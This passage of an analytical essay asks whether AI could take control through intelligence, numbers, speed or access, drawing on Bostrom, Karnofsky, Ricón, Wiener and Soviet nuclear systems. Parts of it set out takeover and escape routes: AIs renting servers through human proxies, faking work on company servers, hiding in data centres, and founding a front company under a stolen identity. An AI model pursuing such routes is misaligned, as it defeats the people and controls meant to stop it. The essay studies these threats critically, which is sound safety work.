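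But the law sets a minimum number of responses and doesn't require them to come from intelligence. Some can come from thinking, as when an engineer finds a new use for an old tool, and others from access to resources. A motorist with a spare tyre can deal with a puncture that might strand a cleverer motorist without one. An AI that controls backup generators, reserve funds and several communication networks may have many responses without being very inventive. It still has to choose the right one, but a prepared list could be enough for familiar attacks. Intelligence matters most when people do something the list doesn't cover.

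The assumption about different outcomes can also fail, because one precaution often works against several threats. If each response can bring up to k disturbances to the same outcome, the minimum falls by log₂ k bits. In the example, k = 4 would reduce it from 2 bits to 0, so four responses could be enough to produce the same outcome every time. An AI running in many data centres has this kind of protection, because it hardly matters which one people shut down.

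People who try to keep AI under control are also regulators, so the law applies to them too. A superintelligence would be dangerous partly because it could cause disturbances for which nobody had prepared a response.

### How much of an advantage is intelligence?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, suggested that a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have much larger brains than mice but don't rule them. Davis also observed that a much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power.

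In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks and furniture from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from what other people have discovered and from his ability to coordinate with them. Building the atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat more intelligent than one person is therefore unlikely to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

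This changes what the gorilla comparison supports, because humanity as a whole came to dominate gorillas, while a single human without inherited knowledge would have been little threat to them. Grace thinks AI may be even better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. But a person's power in society also depends on having a job, a vote, money or an office, and people could refuse all of these to AI. AI's access to power would then depend partly on human decisions, not only on its intelligence.

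The evidence from differences among people is harder to interpret. Grace cites rough estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with abstract reasoning skill than with height. But *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* points out that charisma has a cognitive side that people don't usually count as intelligence, so politicians may be smarter than they seem. A commenter on Patel's original post asks whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can matter a great deal even if the most intelligent person doesn't end up in charge.

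Grace uses chess ratings to answer another objection, that people are too alike for such comparisons to mean much. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, while the gap between an amateur and someone making random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range is wide, at least in chess. Still, no human has ever surpassed the rest of civilisation combined, which is what Bostrom's superpowers require. Grace's evidence is therefore much stronger against a small lead in intelligence being enough for control than against an enormous one being enough.

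Grace also sees no reason to assume that intelligence eventually outweighs every other advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that David has a thousand times as many resources as Charlotte, and that his grow by 5% a year. If Charlotte's greater intelligence makes hers grow by 20% a year, she overtakes him after about 52 years. If it makes them grow by only 6%, she needs about 730 years, and David has all that time to change the rules. How soon the more intelligent side overtakes the other, if it does, depends on how much faster its intelligence lets it gain resources and on how large a head start the other side has.

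### Objections to superhuman AI itself

The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that "smarter than humans" means anything in the first place. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly makes five objections:

- Intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do.
- No mind is truly general, and one that tries to do everything will lose to specialised minds.
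- Reproducing human thought in another material may cost too much.
- Each dimension of intelligence has a limit, which might not be far above the human level.
- Progress depends on more than intelligence.

Sotala has a good reply to the first point. An AI doesn't have to be superior in every dimension, only in the ones that matter for gaining power. Those might include skill at cyberattacks, biological warfare or manipulating people, but they don't include the squirrel's memory. How much skill an AI needs depends on the defences it faces, so no fixed level is dangerous in all circumstances.

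The reply weakens the claim that control requires superintelligence. An AI that was outstanding at manipulation and cyberattacks could be worse than most people at almost everything else. It would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers practically every field, but it might still be able to take over. Sotala draws this conclusion himself, and warns that people who watch only for superintelligence could miss a "dumb" AI with just the abilities it needs.

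Kelly's second objection is weaker now that general-purpose language models do well at many tasks that used to need specialised programs. The third matters little here, since an AI doesn't have to think like a human to outwit one. The fourth may be right, but an AI could have a large advantage over people even if every dimension of intelligence had a limit.

Kelly's last objection, to what he calls "thinkism", is the most relevant to control. Thinkism is the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. No mind could read every existing paper and then explain ageing or produce a working fusion reactor in a day, because some of the necessary data don't exist and experiments take time. Bostrom had argued almost the opposite in a short essay also called *Superintelligence* (2009), where he called human brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in civilisation's development.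 The need for new data and experiments would slow down the DNA scenario, in which the AI has to develop a new technology. It matters much less if the AI can get existing technology by theft or persuasion.

Prediction also has limits. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson discuss chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small errors grow exponentially, so more precise measurements extend forecasts only logarithmically. If errors doubled every day, for instance, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a forecast by only about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable for the same reason, which would make people harder to manipulate.

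A commenter replied that people handle the weather by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball out of the most chaotic regions. As in Ashby's law, having enough responses can make up for a lack of foresight, but this also helps the less intelligent side. Another commenter noted that controllers who check and correct a system frequently can undo the interventions of a much more intelligent opponent, unless the opponent can disable them. Such controllers can also act at random. If someone picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, an opponent trying to guess the result will be right only half the time on average, however intelligent that opponent is. But randomness doesn't protect against an opponent who can win whichever side comes up.

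### Does intelligence bring a motive?

Bostrom's takeover scenario begins with a superintelligence that wants to seize power, and he leaves the origin of that goal to a later chapter. An AI without such a goal might never seek the access it could get. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a specialised AI can't acquire broad goals just by getting better at its task.

The paper's example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. A "desire" here is just a disposition to do whatever the agent believes will bring something about, with no feelings implied. According to the paper, AlphaZero desires a winning position on a digital board but doesn't desire to win chess matches. If it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play. A desire is "productive" if it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger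 is productive because it can lead to a desire for whatever food is nearby. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The world can correct an agent's beliefs but not its desires. Looking out of the window can show that it's raining, but not that one should want rain.
2. New desires therefore come from existing desires or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. A desire confined to one domain can't produce desires that reach beyond it. Wanting a winning position can lead AlphaZero to want to move a pawn, but not to want paper clips.
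4. So a specialised agent can't become a general agent by itself, no matter how intelligent it becomes within its domain.

This is a good argument against the idea that a chess program might improve until it suddenly tried to rule the world, but it doesn't apply to an AI that has a broad goal from the start. The paper accepts that maximising the number of paper clips is a productive desire, because an AI with that goal would have a reason to remove people if it expected them to interfere. It also accepts that people could build general agents on purpose, but considers it unlikely that they would do so by mistake.

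The second step leaves a larger gap than the paper suggests. Training is an outside influence, and people can now give AI agents broad tasks in ordinary language. A system told to make as much money as possible doesn't have to develop a productive goal by itself. An analysis of the word "desire" can't settle whether training can also produce broad goals that nobody intended, because that is an empirical question. The paper does show that intelligence can exist without agency, so a system can be superhuman at its task and still have no reason to pursue control.

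### Enough, but perhaps not needed

According to Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That seems fair, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. But an AI that surpassed all of civilisation at strategy, persuasion and hacking could probably take control if it could communicate with people and had a broad goal that conflicted with human interests. Grace's and Kelly's objections are much stronger against an AI that is only somewhat smarter than the best humans.

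The case that control requires superior intelligence rests almost entirely on the assumption that humans would resist. It holds when people notice the danger in time, are willing and able to act, and face a system with no other advantage that could make up for lower intelligence. Each of these conditions can fail. An AI might already have the access it needs, or its owners might not want to stop it. There might also be very many AIs, each no more intelligent than a person, which Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* treats as a serious possibility.

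## Could AIs no smarter than people take control by numbers and speed?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 on his blog Cold Takes that AI could defeat humanity without any of Bostrom's cognitive superpowers. By "defeat" he meant that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He imagined an AI that could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. His argument goes like this:

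1. It takes far more computing to train such an AI than to run it.
2. Whoever trains the first one can therefore use the same computers to run a huge number of copies.
3. The copies can earn money, rent more computers and find ways to fit more copies on each. There might soon be billions of them.
4. If they all wanted to overthrow humanity and worked together, people would face an opponent about as numerous and as skilled as themselves.

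Karnofsky compares such AIs to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

The fourth step assumes that the AIs share a hostile goal. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AIs that coordinate against them. He considers only whether those AIs could win, and leaves the question of why AIs might coordinate against people to later posts.

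### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing advanced AI would need. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ operations to train and need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The operations used in training could then run one copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 317 million years. If training took a year, the same computers could run about 317 million copies throughout the following year. Karnofsky put the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would add up to about 6% of it.

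The number running at once also depends on how long training takes. If the developer finished in 100 days instead of a year, its computers must have been 3.65 times as powerful, and they could run about 1.2 billion copies at once. AIs also don't need to sleep, so *Counting AGIs* (2024), which compares several estimates of this kind, counts an AI that runs day and night as three people working eight-hour days.

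The result is sensitive to these assumptions, which were made in 2022. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Changing only that figure to hers would reduce the number of copies from 317 million to 32 million, though he notes that using all her central assumptions would give more than 317 million. Training runs are also still far smaller than 10³⁰ operations. *Counting AGIs* projected about 10²⁷ for the largest run of 2026, which by the same calculation would be enough to run only about 300,000 copies for a year.

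### How many copies can run now?

More recent estimates count tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis, GPT-5 was doing the work of about 80 million people.

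But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On a set of software tasks, it used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which would reduce the estimated workforce to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These digital workers could do only the tasks GPT-5 could do, so they weren't yet the all-round remote workers in Karnofsky's argument.

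A method closer to Karnofsky's, dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers. The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) estimates 6.8 million for the whole world, slightly fewer than Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI alone. The estimates differ partly because the definition of a worker differs. A worker in the blog post produces 100 tokens a second, about twelve times as many as a person thinking at 380 words a minute.

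According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If each job still took the same amount of computing, 7 million workers in October 2025 would have become 28 million a year later. Larger models or longer thinking would use up some of that growth.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that the computers used to train a powerful AI will be able to run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the size of computer clusters projected for about 2027. He compares these instances to a country of 50 million geniuses and thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. His figures for number and speed are relevant to Karnofsky's argument, but his conclusion about takeover concerns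 much more intelligent AI, because each of his geniuses is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

Large groups of AIs already work together. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group with about 10,000 agents running at once that solved this mathematical problem in 88 hours, using about 130 billion tokens. A person thinking at 240,000 tokens a day would need more than 2,000 working years to match that. But these agents were exceptionally good at mathematics, so their success isn't evidence of what 10,000 average minds could do.

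### Numbers against speed

A company can't have both the most copies and the fastest copies, because both use the same chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) estimates that a thousand of the specialised chips it predicted for 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The second option makes each copy 30 times faster but reduces total output from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. The *Compute Forecast* predicted that a leading company would choose something in between, running around 300,000 copies at 20 times human thinking speed in early 2027 with only 6% of its computing power.

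Memory also limits the number of copies. José Luis Ricón, in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), objects that Karnofsky counted operations and ignored memory. The older model GPT-3 needs 350 gigabytes of memory, and the 1,024 chips that supposedly trained it had 32 gigabytes each. Those chips could hold only about 90 copies, although by Ricón's count of operations they could have run more than 100,000.

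This objection is partly right, but 90 is too low because many workers can share one stored copy of the model. In the AI 2027 example, each chip stores one 5,000-gigabyte copy and uses it to run 440 workers. Each worker needs only about 25 more gigabytes to keep track of its own work.

Whether numbers or speed matter more depends on the task. Suppose a project includes P hours of work that can be divided among workers, S hours of work that has to be done in order, and W hours of waiting for something in the outside world, such as cells growing in a laboratory. If n workers think at v times human speed, the project takes

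T = W + (S + P/n)/v hours.

The table uses invented values of 1,000 hours for P, 100 for S and 50 for W.

| Workers | Speed | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | 1,150 hours |
| 1,000 | Human | 151 hours |
| 1 | 20 times human | 105 hours |
| 1,000 | 20 times human | About 55 hours |

Here one fast worker finishes sooner than a thousand ordinary ones. Numbers would help more if nearly all the work could be divided, as when AIs look for security flaws in thousands of computer systems or talk to thousands of possible allies. But neither more workers nor more speed can bring the total below 50 hours. An AI that needed to build factories or win people's trust would also have to wait, perhaps for years.

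### Coordination and exact copying

The formula assumes that dividing up the work takes no extra time or effort, which is never true of people. Ricón points out that companies lose time to meetings, hire managers and then managers of managers, and have to replace staff who leave. Copies of an AI might avoid much of this, but they would still have to communicate. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, and the company used a separate AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and guide other groups with them.

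An AI can be copied exactly, so a company that trains one to do a job can have a million that do it equally well, whereas a hospital has to train each surgeon separately. Copies also share weaknesses, so a message that made one of them stop working or reveal a plan would probably work on the others.

Karnofsky's argument requires the AIs to share a goal, but exact copies don't necessarily have the same goals. If two rival companies each tell a copy of the same model to maximise that company's profits, the copies will work against each other.

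### Could people stop them?

The most obvious objection is that people own the servers and can switch them off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe. They could use persuasion, payment or threats to get people to rent servers for them, so that the property officially belonged to a human. They could also stay on a company's servers and fake the work it expected. A fairly small site could house an enormous number of AIs while they earned money and built military equipment.

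Limiting the number of human-level AIs might not prevent them from taking control. If only a few existed, most of the world's computers would be free for other uses, and an AI that escaped could rent some of them through human allies and copy itself onto them.

Ricón is more optimistic about containing AI, because a large model can't run well on home computers and would need space in one of a few big data centres, which their owners could protect. Reviewers of his essay replied that an AI might use part of a data centre without the owner noticing. One also cited a simulation in which spreading a large model's training across computers in eight cities made the training at most 3.5 times slower. These points make escape more plausible, but the AIs would still depend on electricity and hardware that people could cut off if they discovered the escape. Making more copies wouldn't remove that dependence,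 and would make the AIs harder to hide.

A second objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single one could take over. Karnofsky answers that if the AIs are willing to cooperate against people, the outcome depends on their total strength compared with that of humans. That is true, but it again assumes that the AIs share a goal. If half of them remained loyal, people would have as many AIs on their side as against them. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that Karnofsky's scenario will happen, but it doesn't refute his claim about what would follow if it did.

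People might also see warning signs. Karnofsky expects a few AIs to be caught misbehaving, but doubts that this would make the world stop using AI. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government, but start fighting quickly once they see a chance to act together.

But rebels also get betrayed, and a larger conspiracy has more potential informers. Suppose each AI has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan in a given year, independently of the others. A thousand AIs would almost certainly keep the secret for the year, a million would have about a 37% chance, and 317 million would have practically no chance. Betrayal is a less reliable protection against exact copies, because they don't act independently. If one copy wouldn't reveal the plan in a certain situation, the others probably wouldn't either.

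Finally, hundreds of millions of AIs might be less useful than they sound. A manager suddenly given a million new employees would need months to work out what they should all do. A new medicine still has to go through trials, and a new machine has to be built and tested. Before the company had turned its ideas into products, rival countries might attack its data centres or develop similar AI. But a government that feared such attacks might put its AIs in a fortified site with its own power supply, which would make them much harder to switch off. Even a small number of AIs might then have the safe base that Karnofsky thinks they need.

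### One fast planner

Ricón also thinks Karnofsky's large population is unnecessary. To make the case for AI risk more believable, he imagines an AI without the three abilities he finds hardest to accept: it can't improve itself much, invent advanced nanotechnology, or manipulate people better than the most skilled human con artist. Its advantages are speed, memory and better planning. He assumes that someone has given it a harmful goal and that attempts to make it safe have failed.

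He compares this AI to a company the size of Google whose employees can read one another's thoughts, remember as much as they like and think 100 times faster than people do. He believes it could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time. For example, it might use a stolen identity to set up a company and hire an assistant to represent a founder whom nobody ever meets. The company could then order parts and build robots until the AI no longer needed human workers.

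Ricón also describes ways such a plan could fail. Without nanotechnology, the AI needs either human cooperation or many robots, and he isn't sure that anyone can design good robots without trial and error. The AI also depends on rented computers and on people who do business with strangers online, so it could do very little in seventeenth-century London. Ricón therefore thinks better security could change who would win.

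His argument doesn't quite show that an AI no smarter than people could take control. He defines the AI as having a "vastly more accurate" model of the world than a human in the areas that matter for gaining resources, and he says it plans better than people do. These abilities are superhuman, though they fall far short of superintelligence in practically every field. Karnofsky's AIs don't have such abilities individually, so they need large numbers to take control.

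### Is a large group of AIs a superintelligence?

Bostrom would describe some of these systems as superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a session of the reading group on his book, lists three forms:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together. Adding more minds or organising them better can improve it.
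- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, and it doesn't have to be faster than they are.

Vinge called minds that are only faster than human ones "weak superhumanity" and minds that think more deeply "strong superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years.

The dog comparison is a good objection to the idea that speed can replace every other kind of intelligence. Numbers may have the same limit. Ricón leaves open whether enough undergraduates with enough time could achieve whatever John von Neumann could. But Karnofsky's AIs start with human-level minds. People of ordinary human intelligence have already organised coups and built nuclear weapons, so taking control may not require any idea that a human couldn't have.

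Vinge believed that weak superhumanity would be enough to escape human control. He imagined a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly, so each of the guards' days would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to plan an escape. At 100 times human speed, the upper end of Amodei's range, a day would give the prisoner only a little over three months. That is still a large advantage, but guards who checked often and kept changing the locks might be able to cope.

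Whether Karnofsky's group would be a collective superintelligence depends on the comparison. Bostrom requires a group to far outperform every existing cognitive system across many very general areas. An organisation of 317 million skilled workers would probably do much better than any company, but it would be much smaller than humanity's total workforce. If it grew until it could outthink and outproduce everyone else combined, it would meet Bostrom's definition. The group would then be superintelligent, but someone who tested a single copy would find nothing superhuman.

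The AIs might also win before they reached that point. A small army can seize a country of far more people who are just as intelligent, because the army has weapons and acts before anyone can organise against it. If Karnofsky's AIs took control this way, neither the individual AIs nor the group would have to be superintelligent. But their success would depend mainly on surprise and access to weapons, with numbers and speed helping them use both.

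## Could a system with little intelligence be as dangerous if it has the right access?

Each of Karnofsky's AIs is about as capable as a skilled person. On the rival view of the singularity, even a system that nobody would call clever could be as dangerous as a superintelligence, provided it can act on its own and has access to the right equipment. The case for this has four steps:

1. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can cause, whether or not it understands what it is doing.
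2. People have already built weapons that could kill hundreds of millions, and setting them off takes very little thought.
3. A simple system could set them off if nobody had to approve the action and nobody could stop it in time.
4. A superintelligence could do no more harm with the same weapons, so the simple system is just as dangerous.

This system has minimal intelligence, barely enough agency to act, and enormous access. The argument seems right except for its conclusion that such a system is as dangerous as a superintelligence. A superintelligence wouldn't be limited to the weapons it started with, so the comparison depends on whether "dangerous" covers only the harm a system can do at once or also what it could do before and afterwards.

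### Too fast to interrupt

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people can't always step in and correct a machine, even though they made it. A machine doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to outperform them at a task. It may just be faster and more precise, and people may not understand what it did until long after it has finished.

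An off switch doesn't solve this, because someone has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but the patient can't feel what position they are in, and so can't stand up. People can stop a harmful process only if

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm),

where t(harm) is the time from the first wrong step to damage that nobody can undo. If a fault wrecks a turbine in two seconds, and the operator needs one second to notice, one to decide and half a second to reach the switch, the operator is half a second too late.

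The machine's intelligence isn't part of this condition. It can still matter, since a deceptive system could make its operators take longer to notice the problem. But a simple system only has to do its damage before they notice, so even a slow one can be fast enough. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

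Wiener was most worried about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people don't have the data to intervene. He thought automata incapable of learning were probably already being used to prepare for push-button war, and he expected learning machines to follow. Because nobody could train these machines on real nuclear wars, he argued, they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning didn't match what the country wanted, such a machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation.

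Wiener gives good reasons to think that a machine can cause a disaster without being intelligent, but he also thought that more intelligent machines would be harder to control. People want a slave to be both clever and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. For example, he thought that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master.

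### Beating one defence

Critch and Krueger use a biological virus to explain how an AI could be unstoppable without being clever. A virus can destroy a large organism by taking apart its cells to make copies of itself. It isn't more intelligent than the organism in any natural sense. It only has to get past the immune system, a problem in a single domain. Fast replication is one of the narrow abilities they call "minimum viable existential risks". But in 2020 they judged that the AI systems then in use were too limited to threaten human survival.

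The comparison is right that how hard someone is to defeat depends on the defence being attacked, not on their general intelligence. For example, a Nobel laureate's immune system is no harder to beat than anyone else's.

But the laureate also has colleagues who can develop a vaccine. Unlike a body's cells, people can study what is attacking them and plan a response together. A virus that kills one host also hasn't killed the species. Its method of attack came from natural selection, through an enormous number of failures. An AI that copied itself would need either a designer or its own search to find a method that worked.

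Turchin and Denkenberger consider a software version of this threat in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They sort several dozen possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and who or what is acting. One group involves malware with narrow AI, which might be superhuman at finding security flaws or writing deceptive emails but poor at everything else. It couldn't improve itself, but it could spread to a huge number of machines. As power, transport and food production come to depend on computers, a computer failure does more damage, and switching the computers off becomes less of a solution because people would lose heating, food and medicine.

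Turchin and Denkenberger don't think malware that affected only one kind of system, such as cars or home appliances, would be enough to cause extinction. A global catastrophe, they suggest, would require many such programs at once, or one that could infect almost everything, and someone would probably have to design it for maximum damage. If the threat grew gradually, antivirus companies could prepare, and people could turn off the most vulnerable equipment. Even in this fairly pessimistic account, then, a catastrophe would depend heavily on human malice or bad luck.

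Sotala calls the abilities that would be enough to cause serious harm "crucial capabilities". His simplest example is a person authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal. That person could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence, but not without the launch authority.

An AI might not have to steal authority like this. Sotala lists reasons people might free an AI or put it in charge of something important: competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, ethical beliefs, confidence that the AI is safe, or desperation, for example because they are dying anyway.

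### A chess engine and a valve

The blog post *AGI, goals and influence* (2024) argues that a simple control system that can behave chaotically is a major risk if it controls something dangerous, whereas a superhuman chess engine poses little if any risk.

Very simple rules can be chaotic. Imagine a controller that resets a valve once a minute. If the valve is currently open by a fraction x, the controller changes this to

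4x(1 − x).

Mathematicians call this rule the logistic map. If the valve starts 30.0% open, it will be about 4% open after ten minutes, but if it starts 30.1% open, it will be about 62% open. The controller only subtracts and multiplies, yet nobody can predict its behaviour for long without measuring the valve almost perfectly. This would be a nuisance on a garden fountain but could kill people on a chemical reactor. No sensible engineer would choose this rule, though feedback between the parts of a real plant can unintentionally produce similar behaviour.

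A valve controller will never have more access than people give it. The post's author is more interested in AI that could use extortion or persuasion to get more access, but doubted in 2024 that chatbots were close to doing this.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least a million people, across several regions, within a few years at most. They thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause one in the near term, given what the weapons cost and how many countries could produce. They saw much more potential for catastrophe in combining AI with nuclear weapons. A program that launches nuclear missiles could be far simpler than an autonomous drone, which has to fly, navigate and recognise its target, but the program would have access to much more destructive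 weapons.

### How close have nuclear systems come?

Around 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn described an imaginary "doomsday machine". It consisted of a device buried deep underground that could destroy all human life, and a computer connected to sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device, so it would only have to count to five. Kahn used the machine to show that a deterrent could be frightening and reliable but still unacceptable, because nobody could control it. There is no evidence that anyone has built one.

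The closest real system is probably Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed so that it could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. People often call it the Dead Hand. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that it used special missiles to send launch orders directly to the silos, bypassing the usual chain of command. A reserve command post could issue the order under three conditions:

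launch order = preliminary command AND nuclear explosions AND loss of the leadership.

The country's leaders had to give the preliminary command while they were still alive. It didn't launch anything, but without it the system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The post then had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Given the sensors' output, a circuit with three inputs could make this decision.

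Accounts differ on whether a person would have made the decision to launch. *the dead hand* (2009), another blog post, discusses interviews that raise the possibility of a fully automatic system, and doubts that the Soviet Union ever fully deployed one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarises a magazine report in which authority passed to one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. RAND, an American research organisation, describes an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. It lists a false signal from this system as one of three main ways an accidental nuclear war could begin. RAND's description doesn't quite settle whether a person makes the decision, because an officer in a bunker isn't a national leader.

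Podvig provides the best evidence. According to Soviet documents, officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they could switch on in a dangerous period, after warning the other side. The idea didn't have enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Podvig warns that the record is fragmentary, so some doubt remains. It is also unknown how much freedom the reserve post's crew would have had. The United States had rockets for transmitting launch orders too, but someone still had to make an active decision to use them, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*.

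The best evidence is that Soviet officials considered giving a very simple machine the power to start a nuclear strike and decided against it. Their own judgement stopped them, not a lack of machine intelligence.

The best-known false alarm came on the night of September 26, 1983. A Soviet computer that processed data from early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. The crew found no fault in the equipment. But the satellites' visual picture didn't confirm the launches, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. A military commission reportedly concluded that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

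Chatham House, a British research institute, says Petrov trusted a "gut feeling". In Podvig's account, he also had reasons that weren't in the computer's data. He didn't expect an attack out of nowhere, he didn't think the United States would begin one with only a few missiles, and he knew the new system was unreliable.

Turchin and Denkenberger cite Petrov as an example of quick human intervention that prevented a nuclear war, but Podvig thinks the danger was "somewhat exaggerated". There is no evidence that higher commanders were preparing to act on the alarm. At most, they would probably have sent the preliminary command and then waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig's view is more convincing because he traces the steps between an alarm and a launch. The computer that raised the alarm had no access to the missiles.

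Two other Soviet incidents support this. In January 1978, during a senior official's visit, the commander of a radar site ran a training program without telling headquarters. The program simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff's command post. Officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the mistake and ignored the standard procedure. A program that followed the procedure would have put all of them on alert.

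These safeguards depend on policy as well as technology. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has included the possibility that it might use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data about a missile launch, without waiting for an explosion. Podvig thinks this may be meant mainly to create uncertainty, and that the underlying procedure has probably stayed the same. But if a country did launch on warning, its sensors and software would have far more influence over whether a war began, even if they were no more intelligent than before.

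### A calculation with invented numbers

One way to compare a simple system with a brilliant one is to estimate how many lives each would cost in an average year:

expected yearly loss = r × s × h,

where r is the number of wrong actions the system takes in a year, s is the chance that nobody stops a given one, and h is the number of lives lost if nobody does.

Suppose a crude trigger controls a nuclear arsenal. No human checks it, it launches by mistake once in a thousand years on average, and a launch kills a billion people. A brilliant AI adviser makes ten dangerous mistakes a year, but it can only advise a small office. The staff catch all but one mistake in a thousand, and each one they miss kills 100 people. The last two rows each change one number.

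| System | Wrong actions a year (r) | Chance nobody stops one (s) | Lives lost (h) | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude trigger | 0.001 | 1 | 1 billion | 1,000,000 |
| Confined adviser | 10 | 0.001 | 100 | 1 |
| Crude trigger with a human check | 0.001 | 1/30 | 1 billion | About 33,000 |
| Adviser connected to the arsenal | 10 | 0.001 | 1 billion | 10,000,000 |

The trigger's expected loss is a million times the adviser's, although the adviser is far more intelligent and makes many more mistakes. The trigger becomes much safer if people check its orders and let through only one false order in thirty. That fraction comes from the mistaken Soviet alert, and officers might be more or less careful with a launch order.

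Connecting the adviser to the arsenal makes it ten million times more dangerous without changing its intelligence, which seems to strongly support the claim that access matters most. But calculating the adviser's danger from its present access assumes that it will stay confined. A brilliant adviser might persuade someone to connect it to the arsenal, which the trigger could never do. If just one in ten of the adviser's undetected mistakes led to its using the arsenal, the adviser and the trigger would have about the same expected loss.

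The average of a million deaths a year can also be misleading, because in almost every year the trigger would kill nobody. The chance of a launch within 50 years would be only 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, so fifty years without an accident would be weak evidence that the trigger was safe.

The result depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured for a machine like this. Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. If the trigger went wrong only once in a million years, the expected loss would fall to 1,000 lives a year. The three quantities can also change together. Podvig notes that a false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis, partly because people have more reason to believe it.

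Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against measuring an AI's overall danger by multiplying its scores for capability, autonomy, access and other properties, because a single zero would make the total zero. An AI adviser with no tools might score zero for direct access, but people could still act on its advice. A trigger that fires once and then stops working might score zero for persistence, even though firing once could be enough to cause the harm.

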